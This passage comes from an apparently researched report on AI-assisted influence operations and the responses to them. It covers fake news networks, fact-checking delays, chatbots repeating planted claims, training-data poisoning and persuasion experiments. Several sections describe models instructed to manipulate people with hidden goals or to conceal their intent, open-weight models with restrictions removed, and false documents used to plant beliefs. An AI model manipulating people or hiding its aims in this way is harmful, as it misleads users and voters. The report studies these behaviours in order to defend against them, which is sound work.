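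Experiments now support part of the forecast. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without a human directing them. But if agents fall into the same patterns as earlier campaigns, some detectors built for those campaigns may still catch them.

Real operations have adopted parts of the idea. Anthropic found operators who kept shared files of approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection. Their AI tools loaded these files automatically, so people producing content for the same campaign no longer needed to coordinate or even know about each other. The Istanbul company that targeted Malaysian elections ran about a thousand accounts through one platform, mainly to inflate likes and views. People chose the goals and built the system in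 both cases, and neither operation was a self-directing swarm that wins over a community through conversation.

### Fewer posts and longer nights

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports no major increase in the number of active covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, though an increase would be expected if operators were deploying swarms widely. The company, a vendor with an interest in showing that its methods work, trained software to identify these accounts and compared their behaviour over that period. The number of active accounts varied between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the accounts halved their output.

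The accounts also began to look more like those of ordinary users. They posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their owners were asleep. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. The median number of languages used by pro-Russian accounts rose from two to six, which the company thinks is probably due to AI translation. The company suggests that operators are trying to stand out from low-quality AI content and avoid the platform's detectors.

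These changes would weaken the clues that once gave operations away, such as Chinese accounts posting during Beijing office hours. However, AI's role in the changes is inferred, and operators could have slowed their accounts down without it. Two Six Technologies puts its models' average precision at 86 per cent, so roughly one in seven flagged accounts may not belong in the data. It also looked only for accounts that at least sometimes take an openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese line, which excludes personas that discuss only another country's politics. The analysis is therefore decent evidence that crude swarms have not flooded X, but much weaker evidence about well-disguised ones.

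### How investigators found the 70 news sites

Anthropic traced a group of fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Each site had its own invented reporters and looked like a separate local newsroom, so a reader of one would have had little reason to connect it with the others.

Anthropic detected the coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another while accounts on X spread the links. The operators had also registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them all as a single deployment on shared infrastructure. This let Anthropic's investigators connect the sites to one another and to a single operator's Claude account. The network's more than 250 commenting accounts were created in the same period, mostly in June and July, and many used AI-generated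 portraits.

Investigators had used all of these clues before language models existed. AI removed the need for 70 newsrooms, but it encouraged the operators to run everything through one automated system, which gave the sites a shared publishing schedule and address. An operator could separate the sites by using different hosts, schedules and instructions for each, but that would take more work and money, which a firm selling influence to several clients has reason to avoid.

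### What AI companies can see, and where their view ends

Social media companies usually first see an operation once its content is circulating. The company that provides the AI may see it earlier, while the operators are still planning the campaign, inventing personas and choosing targets. It can also see the operators' instructions, which never appear in public and can be very repetitive even when the resulting posts are varied. Anthropic found operators reusing the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

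Operators also tell chatbots who they are. The people working for Iranian propaganda institutions used software to hide their location and registered for Claude with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their cities, employers and roles in their conversations with it. Even an operation with hardly any employees can leave the AI company a detailed record of itself.

Even a small use of AI can expose a large operation. The people promoting the supposed institute in Israel used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, and asked it to hide any sign that they spoke Russian. OpenAI traced those posts to the institute's website, which contained copied research and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's models had written none of this material. The operators had also missed a clue on the website, which called a German government the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for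 traffic lights in Russian and several other Slavic languages instead of the English "traffic-light coalition".

An AI company can't directly see what happens to content after it leaves the company's service. Anthropic then depends on other companies' data, public reporting and its own searches to learn where the material went. It also doesn't always discover an operation itself. Its investigation of the radio station in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian mercenaries. Banning an account also has limited effect when the operator has others. The fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

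Providers lose this view entirely when an operation runs its own copy of an open-weight model, as CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, does. According to the security company Recorded Future, cited in Deschamps's *La désinformation assistée par IA ?* (2026), the network created at least 141 fake French outlets between February and June 2025. It fills them with press articles rewritten with its own copies of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, with the restrictions removed. Because CopyCop runs these copies itself, Meta has no record of the instructions and no account to close.

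Open-weight models are also harder to identify from their text than commercial ones. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the right company for nearly all texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35 per cent of texts by models from eight other developers, many of which release their models' weights. It attributed most texts by some recent Chinese models to Claude, possibly because their developers had trained them on Claude's output.

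But some of CopyCop's articles revealed how the network made them. Icard and colleagues examined 2,646 articles from 84 of its French sites and found traces of the model's instructions on 50 of the sites, much as DCWeekly had published its model's notes two years earlier. Some articles switched into English, and in others the model introduced itself as an expert with 30 years' experience. One ended with the model's ten-point checklist of what it had done, which included condemning President Macron, describing Putin positively and removing all mention of other media.

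Nearly 10 per cent of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 per cent in a collection from the mainstream French press. Searching for copied text therefore still worked, even though the operation could have used a language model to reword everything. Models tend to change AI-written text less than human text, so Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles to narrow down which model the network had used. The results supported Recorded Future's identification of Llama 3, but also suggested that the network had used models from the French company Mistral.

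CopyCop's operators could have removed most of these traces by paying someone to read the articles before publication.

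## Why does rebuttal lag, and can AI speed it up?

Stories planted by a network of fake news sites can keep circulating after the network is exposed. To counter them, someone has to notice each story, gather evidence against it and publish a correction, which then has to reach the people who saw the original. This often takes most of a day, while a false claim usually spreads fastest in its first few hours.

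### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him at school. The accusation was false, and the man was probably AI-generated. Whoever made the video used the name of one of Talarico's former pupils.

Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the false accusation in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other independent researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar false accusation against Minnesota governor Tim Walz during the 2024 campaign.

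The correction came the next day. A fact-checker for Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) phoned the real former pupil, who said that he wasn't the man in the video and that Talarico had been "a great teacher". A detector also rated the clips more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated, but the phone call was much better evidence. The fact-checker could make that call because the operators had used the name of someone a reporter could find, which would not have been the case if they had invented a witness.

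Even with this fairly quick correction, the video went unchallenged for most of a day. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB, reports that copies of the removed video were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

### How long corrections take

A day is a fairly normal delay for professional fact-checkers. In *Hoaxy* (2016), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues found that the sharing of fact-checks typically lagged behind the sharing of false stories by 10 to 20 hours.

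X relies on its users instead. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note. On average, these posts get half of their reposts within 6.25 hours.

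Notes reduce sharing once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note was attached. Combining that figure with the half-life gives a rough idea of how much speed matters.

| Delay before the note appears | Reposts still to come | Share of all reposts the note prevents |
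|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 41% |
| 6.25 hours | 50% | 23% |
| 18.1 hours | 13% | 6% |

The calculation assumes that reposting halves every 6.25 hours. Real posts spread less regularly, and a late note can prevent more reposts if a celebrity shares the post on its third day. Still, a note that arrives after the median delay probably prevents only a small part of the spread.

Writing and rating notes both add to the delay. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear and the verdict on it took another 7.2 hours. Some posts wait far longer than the median. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median wait for a first helpful note was 15.3 hours, but the average was 65.7 hours, nearly three days.

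Most posts with a proposed note never get a public one. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that no note reached helpful status on 91 per cent of such posts. Some of those posts were presumably accurate and some of the notes poor, so the figure isn't the share of false claims that went unanswered. Notes can also disappear after they are displayed, because raters keep voting. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that this happened to 30 per cent of the 43,782 notes displayed on X up to July 2024.

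Small languages have almost no coverage in Community Notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, counted 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, and 42 of them had no notes rated helpful. An operator can now publish in any of these languages at no extra cost.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025 when it stopped paying professional fact-checkers there. It has released much less data than X. In September 2025, Meta executive Guy Rosen said users had written more than 15,000 notes, of which about 6 per cent had been published.

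### How false claims get into chatbot answers

The morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's chatbot Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the accusation. Brandt attributes this finding to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. People who had never seen the video and only asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse could therefore learn the false claim from a tool they trusted more than an unknown account on X.

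A chatbot with web access writes its answer from the pages it finds. If a story is hours old, the only pages about it may be the operator's own and those of people repeating it. Researchers call this gap in reliable information a data void. Chatbots used to be less exposed to it because they often declined to answer questions about recent news. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which republishes NewsGuard's findings, they declined 31 per cent of such questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun searching the live web.

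Operators can also make a claim look well sourced. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot* describes a claim that Human Rights Watch had reported that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying as they tried to cross a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 such deaths on all the country's borders in four years. But 11 sites in the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 websites posing as news outlets, repeated the larger figure, and a system that counts pages could treat them as 11 independent sources.

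It is less clear that Russia publishes all this material to influence chatbots. In a small analysis reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of this and concluded that chatbots can cite Kremlin-linked sites simply because nothing better is available. Brandt likewise thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. Either way, publishing a reliable page on the subject should help.

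False pages can also enter a model's training data, where they may be harder to correct. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities until the models gave the false answer at least 95.8 per cent of the time. The models then played a game in which the choice of card depended on knowing the capital. Further training on true documents restored the correct answers about capitals but not the correct card choices.

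### How often chatbots repeat falsehoods

NewsGuard's regular audits give the most alarming figures. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information rose from 18 to 35 per cent in the year to August 2025. In January 2026 NewsGuard put it at more than 28 per cent across 11 AI tools. Some questions in the 2025 audit were deliberate attempts to get round the model's safeguards, so the rate for ordinary users is probably lower.

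NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is a more useful test for ordinary users because it also covered search engines. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers failed completely. Search engines failed completely on 18 of 120 results pages, meaning that every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Most of the other unsuccessful answers were muddled, for example with a warning several paragraphs down.

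The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries mostly debunked the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing mostly did not. Google objected that many of the summaries counted as failures gave useful context, and that few people ask such questions.

These results are reassuring about older stories. NPR collected its answers in mid-July 2026 about stories dating back as far as December, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked every one. The Talarico accusation, by contrast, was less than a day old. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76 per cent of those that none had. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference. However, Full Fact, a British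 fact-checking charity, saw something similar in its own trial. It found 39 major chatbot errors in five months, and some of the chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing its articles.

Delays in human fact-checking thus seem to delay chatbots' corrections too. Chatbots are most likely to repeat a planted story in the hours before anyone publishes a correction. After that, they can spread the correction to people who would never have visited a fact-checker's website.

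### Why a belief can outlast its correction

People who accept a correction may still be influenced by the original claim. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People remembered the correction but still used the paint to explain the smoke. They did this much less when the correction came with another cause, such as arson. A denial alone leaves the event unexplained, and people seem to fall back on the explanation they already have.

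Feelings about a person can also persist after a correction. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson gave participants damaging false information about a political candidate and then corrected it. They believed the correction but still liked the candidate less than people who had never encountered the claim did.

Labeling a video as fake may not solve this problem. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and told some of them beforehand that it was fake. Most of those who were warned still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. The researchers can't rule out that people thought the task required them to use the video. Even so, the findings suggest that some of the 850,000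 viewers of the Talarico video could have accepted that it was fake and still trusted him a little less, while Texans were already voting.

Corrections still usually reduce false beliefs, and Johnson and Seifert's result suggests they work better when they offer an alternative explanation. For example, saying that a Russian group made the video, and why, gives people an explanation to replace the accusation.

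### When real evidence is called fake

The spread of convincing fakes also helps people who want to deny something true, a benefit the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. The largest test of it, *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but the researchers found no such benefit when people had watched it on video.

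That was encouraging, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. Viewers now often mistake real footage for AI, so such denials may work better against video too, although nobody seems to have repeated the video experiments since the newest generators appeared. If the denials do work, fact-checkers will have to prove that real events happened as well as debunk false ones.

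### What AI adds to a fact-checker's work

In one respect, AI makes more work for fact-checkers. The most persuasive chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation. If each claim took an hour to check, a single conversation would take roughly three working days. Fact-checkers also don't normally see private conversations.

A more basic difficulty is that an operator could have a chatbot give only true facts that favour one side, which would leave a fact-checker with nothing to mark as false. Crowd-written notes have some advantage here because they can add missing context to a post whose literal claims are true, as Arora and colleagues point out. But raters who usually disagree must still approve the note, and they may find it harder to agree on which facts are missing from an argument over immigration than on whether a photograph is genuine.

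### Fewer public institutions to answer

As this work grew, the US government dismantled much of its own capacity to do it. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. CISA, the agency that protects election infrastructure, put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had once directed. Officials argued that such offices had encouraged censorship of Americans or duplicated other work.

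These offices could speed up attribution because they had intelligence that journalists lack. In October 2024 a video circulated that appeared to show someone destroying postal ballots in Pennsylvania. The FBI, CISA and the Director of National Intelligence's office publicly attributed it to Russian operators the next day. Two years later, Brandt's account of the Talarico video relies on private researchers for attribution.

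Meta's change matters beyond its own sites because volunteers who write crowd-sourced notes often depend on professional fact-checkers. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely as other notes to cite fact-checkers. Cuts to professional fact-checking could therefore weaken both crowd-written notes and chatbot answers. In September 2026, Google and Microsoft announced safeguards for the midterms, but their tools repeated the Talarico accusation a month later.

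The European Union has kept more of its capacity, but that capacity is uneven. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that the French media regulator, Arcom, has formally ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block sanctioned Russian media accounts in France. Spain held a general election on 29 November 2026, but the national authority that oversees platforms under EU law lacked the powers to press them to act. Unfounded claims of electoral fraud made up a quarter of the disinformation that Spanish fact-checkers debunked around the vote. The European Commission had still not updated its election guidelines by early December, with France and Poland due to vote in 2027.

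### AI conversations that correct false beliefs

AI can also argue for the truth. The best-known evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which found that talking with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth among people who held it. More than 2,000 Americans described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed it with the model for three rounds, and the rest chatted about something unrelated. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

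The reduction was much larger than researchers had come to expect from people with such firm beliefs. A chatbot can answer the particular evidence that convinced someone, and it doesn't get tired or annoyed.

Later experiments support the finding and help explain it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations largely stopped working when the model could not use evidence.

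But the same method can spread the theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief when told to argue for the theory as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it, and the standard version did about the same. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories. Developers who enforce accuracy can therefore give the truth some advantage, but an operator with an open-weight model can leave the instruction out. A second conversation undid the increase in belief, but this only helps people who have one.

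Chatbots can also help people check the news. MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an experiment in which 67 people judged headlines over four weeks and were 21 per cent more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help. But the help may not teach them much. Rani and colleagues' paper on the experiment reports that by the fourth week participants did worse on new headlines without the chatbot than they had at the start.

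### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, although human volunteers still decide which ones appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one such system. About 13 per cent of its notes were rated helpful, compared with 18 per cent of human notes, and its successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to reach that status, compared with 5.9 hours for human ones. The comparison is unfair to the AI, which often had to submit later and so collected fewer ratings. On posts that had notes of both kinds, the AI's notes got better ratings, according to Arora and colleagues. Its success rate was also higher than that of 85 per cent of individual human writers, though below the human average, which a minority of very good writers raise.

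Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X, report that by September 2026 AI writers had helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86 per cent. Their own system, the Community Writer, produced 52 per cent of all helpful notes in June while using 22 per cent of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI. The team has an interest in the system's success, but outsiders can check much of this because X publishes the notes and ratings.

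There are now too few people to rate the notes. Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, and 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer. An AI could write a note within minutes of a post, but the note could still wait hours for volunteers to look at it.

Reusing notes they have already approved can save them time. Arora and colleagues took 340 false or misleading claims that had received notes on X and searched for them on Bluesky, a rival platform. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 matches. In nearly half of the matches, the note already existed when the Bluesky post appeared, so a correction could in principle have been instant. They then built a system that finds such matches automatically for about $151 per million posts. In a sample of its matches that they checked, 73 per cent of the notes fitted the post.

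### What defenders need that operators don't

An operator could tolerate that error rate, because a propaganda site's other articles still work when a quarter of them miss the point. A platform that attached the wrong note to a quarter of the posts it labelled would insult many innocent users and give everyone a reason to ignore its notes. The researchers therefore chose the model that made the fewest false matches, even though it rejected about a third of the correct ones. Accurate rebuttal also takes longer when the evidence doesn't exist yet. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models struggled to predict the ratings but did better when given selected evidence. Someone has to collect that evidence first, which in the Talarico case meant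 making a phone call.

Defenders also need people to listen. Costello's participants were paid volunteers in a study. Someone who is sure of a conspiracy theory has little reason to open a chatbot designed to refute it. Operators have trouble finding willing listeners too, but they can hide who they are and join existing conversations. A fact-checker who used fake personas this way would lose the public's trust once discovered.

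However, some people look for corrections themselves. X chooses posts for its AI note writers partly based on whether users have asked its chatbot, Grok, if the posts are true. These users are checking without being prompted, and an accurate answer within a minute would reach them while the post is still spreading.

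## How well do people resist AI persuasion, and what helps them?

An influence operation that escapes investigators and fact-checkers can still fail to convince the people it reaches. Many people resist AI persuasion. Even the AI that outperformed champion debaters in Britain failed to win over about half of the people who initially disagreed with it.

### Who changes their mind less

Firm opinions give some protection, which probably helps explain why chatbots changed fewer votes in the United States than in Canada and Poland. Merely disagreeing with a chatbot gives much less protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that people who started out opposed to a chatbot's position argued back more and felt angrier. But in the large British experiments of 2025, people who disagreed at the start shifted further than average, partly because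 their views had further to shift.

Chatbots also tend to have less effect on people who distrust AI, according to two earlier studies cited in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). This is only a correlation, and people who distrust AI may be warier of strangers' arguments in general.

Knowing about AI may do little to help people resist its persuasion. Yazan and colleagues had a chatbot argue against experts' advice on a flood barrier. They found that people with higher AI literacy thought the chatbot less competent, but AI literacy had no detectable relationship with how far the chatbot lowered people's confidence in the experts.

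*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed the reliable chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

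The questions were deliberately hard, with two possible answers each, and students in a pilot did no better than guessing. Expertise in the subject did not predict resistance in the experiments, although people who knew more could presumably have caught more errors. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard about things resisted best. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with the chatbots' success.

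In politics, people rarely get the kind of feedback that helped these participants. After a conversation about immigration, for example, usually no one tells them which arguments were misleading.

### Whether people notice

Most people don't notice when a chatbot is steering them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books to promote. Readers who used an ordinary search engine that listed those books near the top chose one of them 22.4 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. Readers who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them chose one 61.2 per cent of the time, and only 22 per cent of these chatbot users noticed any bias. Those who did notice could usually identify the promoted books.

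When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, only 15 per cent noticed, but the share choosing a promoted book also fell, to 40.7 per cent. That was still nearly double the share with the search engine. An operator whose persona must never seem pushy may therefore have to accept a weaker effect.

People may also mistake agreement for honesty. In Maier, Wong and colleagues' *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed with an adviser how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The more the adviser, human or AI, agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. A persona that spends its first few weeks in a chat group agreeing with everyone would presumably seem less manipulative too.

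### Models with instructions to manipulate

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether instructing a model to manipulate people makes it more effective at influencing them. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency, and another, with the same hidden goal, not to deceive anyone or make things up. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI.

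The researchers then asked participants to act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They had invented the charities, funds and supplements, but participants didn't learn this until afterwards. The percentages below come from the researchers' published counts. The rows on switching cover only participants who began on the other side.

| Topic and outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
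|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave money to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked a bonus on their plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

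Behaviour changed less than opinion. On policy, the AI instructed not to deceive raised the share of people switching sides by 14 percentage points compared with the cards, but raised the share willing to sign a petition by only 5 points. The differences in donations could be due to chance. The health results were weaker still, perhaps because the cards on that topic looked like customer reviews, which people may find convincing, and because participants found the chatbot repetitive.

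In the policy conversations, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its messages that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but didn't significantly change any of the policy outcomes. The instruction did help the model change people's choice of supplement. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because a model may use guilt when a conversation is already going badly.

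Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to sign up or pay, even though the conversations strengthened their existing beliefs less often. Nearly everything else known about resistance to AI persuasion comes from studies of Americans and Britons, so it may not hold in many of the countries where operators work.

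People can also trust an AI's advice without acting on it. Maier and colleagues found that participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. Yet those who talked to it planned to donate an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The AI had no instructions to push for a larger or smaller donation, and when it suggested an amount, the amount was similar to what the human advisers suggested. The experiment is good evidence that trust in an AI doesn't change behaviour by itself, but it didn't test how much a trusted AI could change behaviour if instructed to.

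### Labels that name the author

Telling people that an AI wrote a message would be the simplest protection, but it did not make messages less persuasive in an experiment with 1,601 Americans (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*). Everyone read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

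The messages moved people by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the change was so small. However, older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

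Earlier research had given some reason to expect labels to have a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites experiments in which people judged arguments less persuasive, or liked vaccine messages less, when these were labeled as AI-written. But people can dislike the source of a message and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that AI-written arguments tend to rely on facts and logic, which seem credible whoever presents them. They expect that labels might be more effective against AI that tells personal stories and tries to sound human.

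### Warnings that name the motive

Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning instead of a label, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a model that tried to change their views.

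In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. One question was whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The model argued against each person's starting view, but if that view was near the middle, the researchers chose the model's side at random.

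Across both experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 36.8 to 59.5). People who got no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the model's position, so a reduction of that size would leave a shift of about 4.4 points (3.4 to 5.3 across the interval).

That calculation makes the result look more exact than it is. The shift without a warning varied so much between studies and topics that the interval around 8.4 points runs from 0.5 to 16.3. Orchinik and Rand also averaged the warning's effect in points and got a reduction of 2.1, which would leave 6.4 of the 8.4 points. The halving is therefore an average of percentages, and the warning may remove a smaller share of the largest shifts.

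The warning may have blocked more of the real persuasion than the percentage suggests. Because the model nearly always argued against people's starting views, some of the measured change may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale, which happens when people answer the same question twice and which a warning can't prevent.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take. This extra information had no detectable benefit. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference between them. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was indistinguishable from no change.

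### Why the motive matters more

Psychologists have long argued that people read a message differently once they recognise it as an attempt to influence them. They look for what it leaves out and think of replies. An "AI-generated" label identifies the author of a message but doesn't warn people that the author may want something from them. If people think of AI as a neutral source of information, the label won't prompt them to read the message this way.

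Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared labeling a chatbot as AI with also disclosing its instructions. In July 2026, just before EU rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves took effect, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that a campaign was supposedly using to promote a policy. The chatbot moved people who saw no notice by 12.6 points, and those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation by 13.1. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal, and moved by only 6.3 points.

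The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent of people knew they had talked to an AI, and almost a third of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who read the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, thought worse of the campaign and favoured stronger penalties against it.

The notice contained several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose might alarm people more than learning which policy it supports. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning had a similar effect in percentage terms without revealing any instructions, which suggests that people may only need to know that a hidden motive is possible.

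Warnings can also protect false beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 per cent. Warned participants wrote more and argued harder than those who got no warning, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

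The researchers found no sign that this warning worked better or worse on strong partisans, people who already distrusted AI, or people who said they knew the topic well. The warning also slightly lowered trust in chatbots in general. An operator could use the same method to discredit a chatbot that corrects the operator's claims, by telling each side that the chatbot belongs to the other. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their own, more neutral warning would also make people resist accurate corrections.

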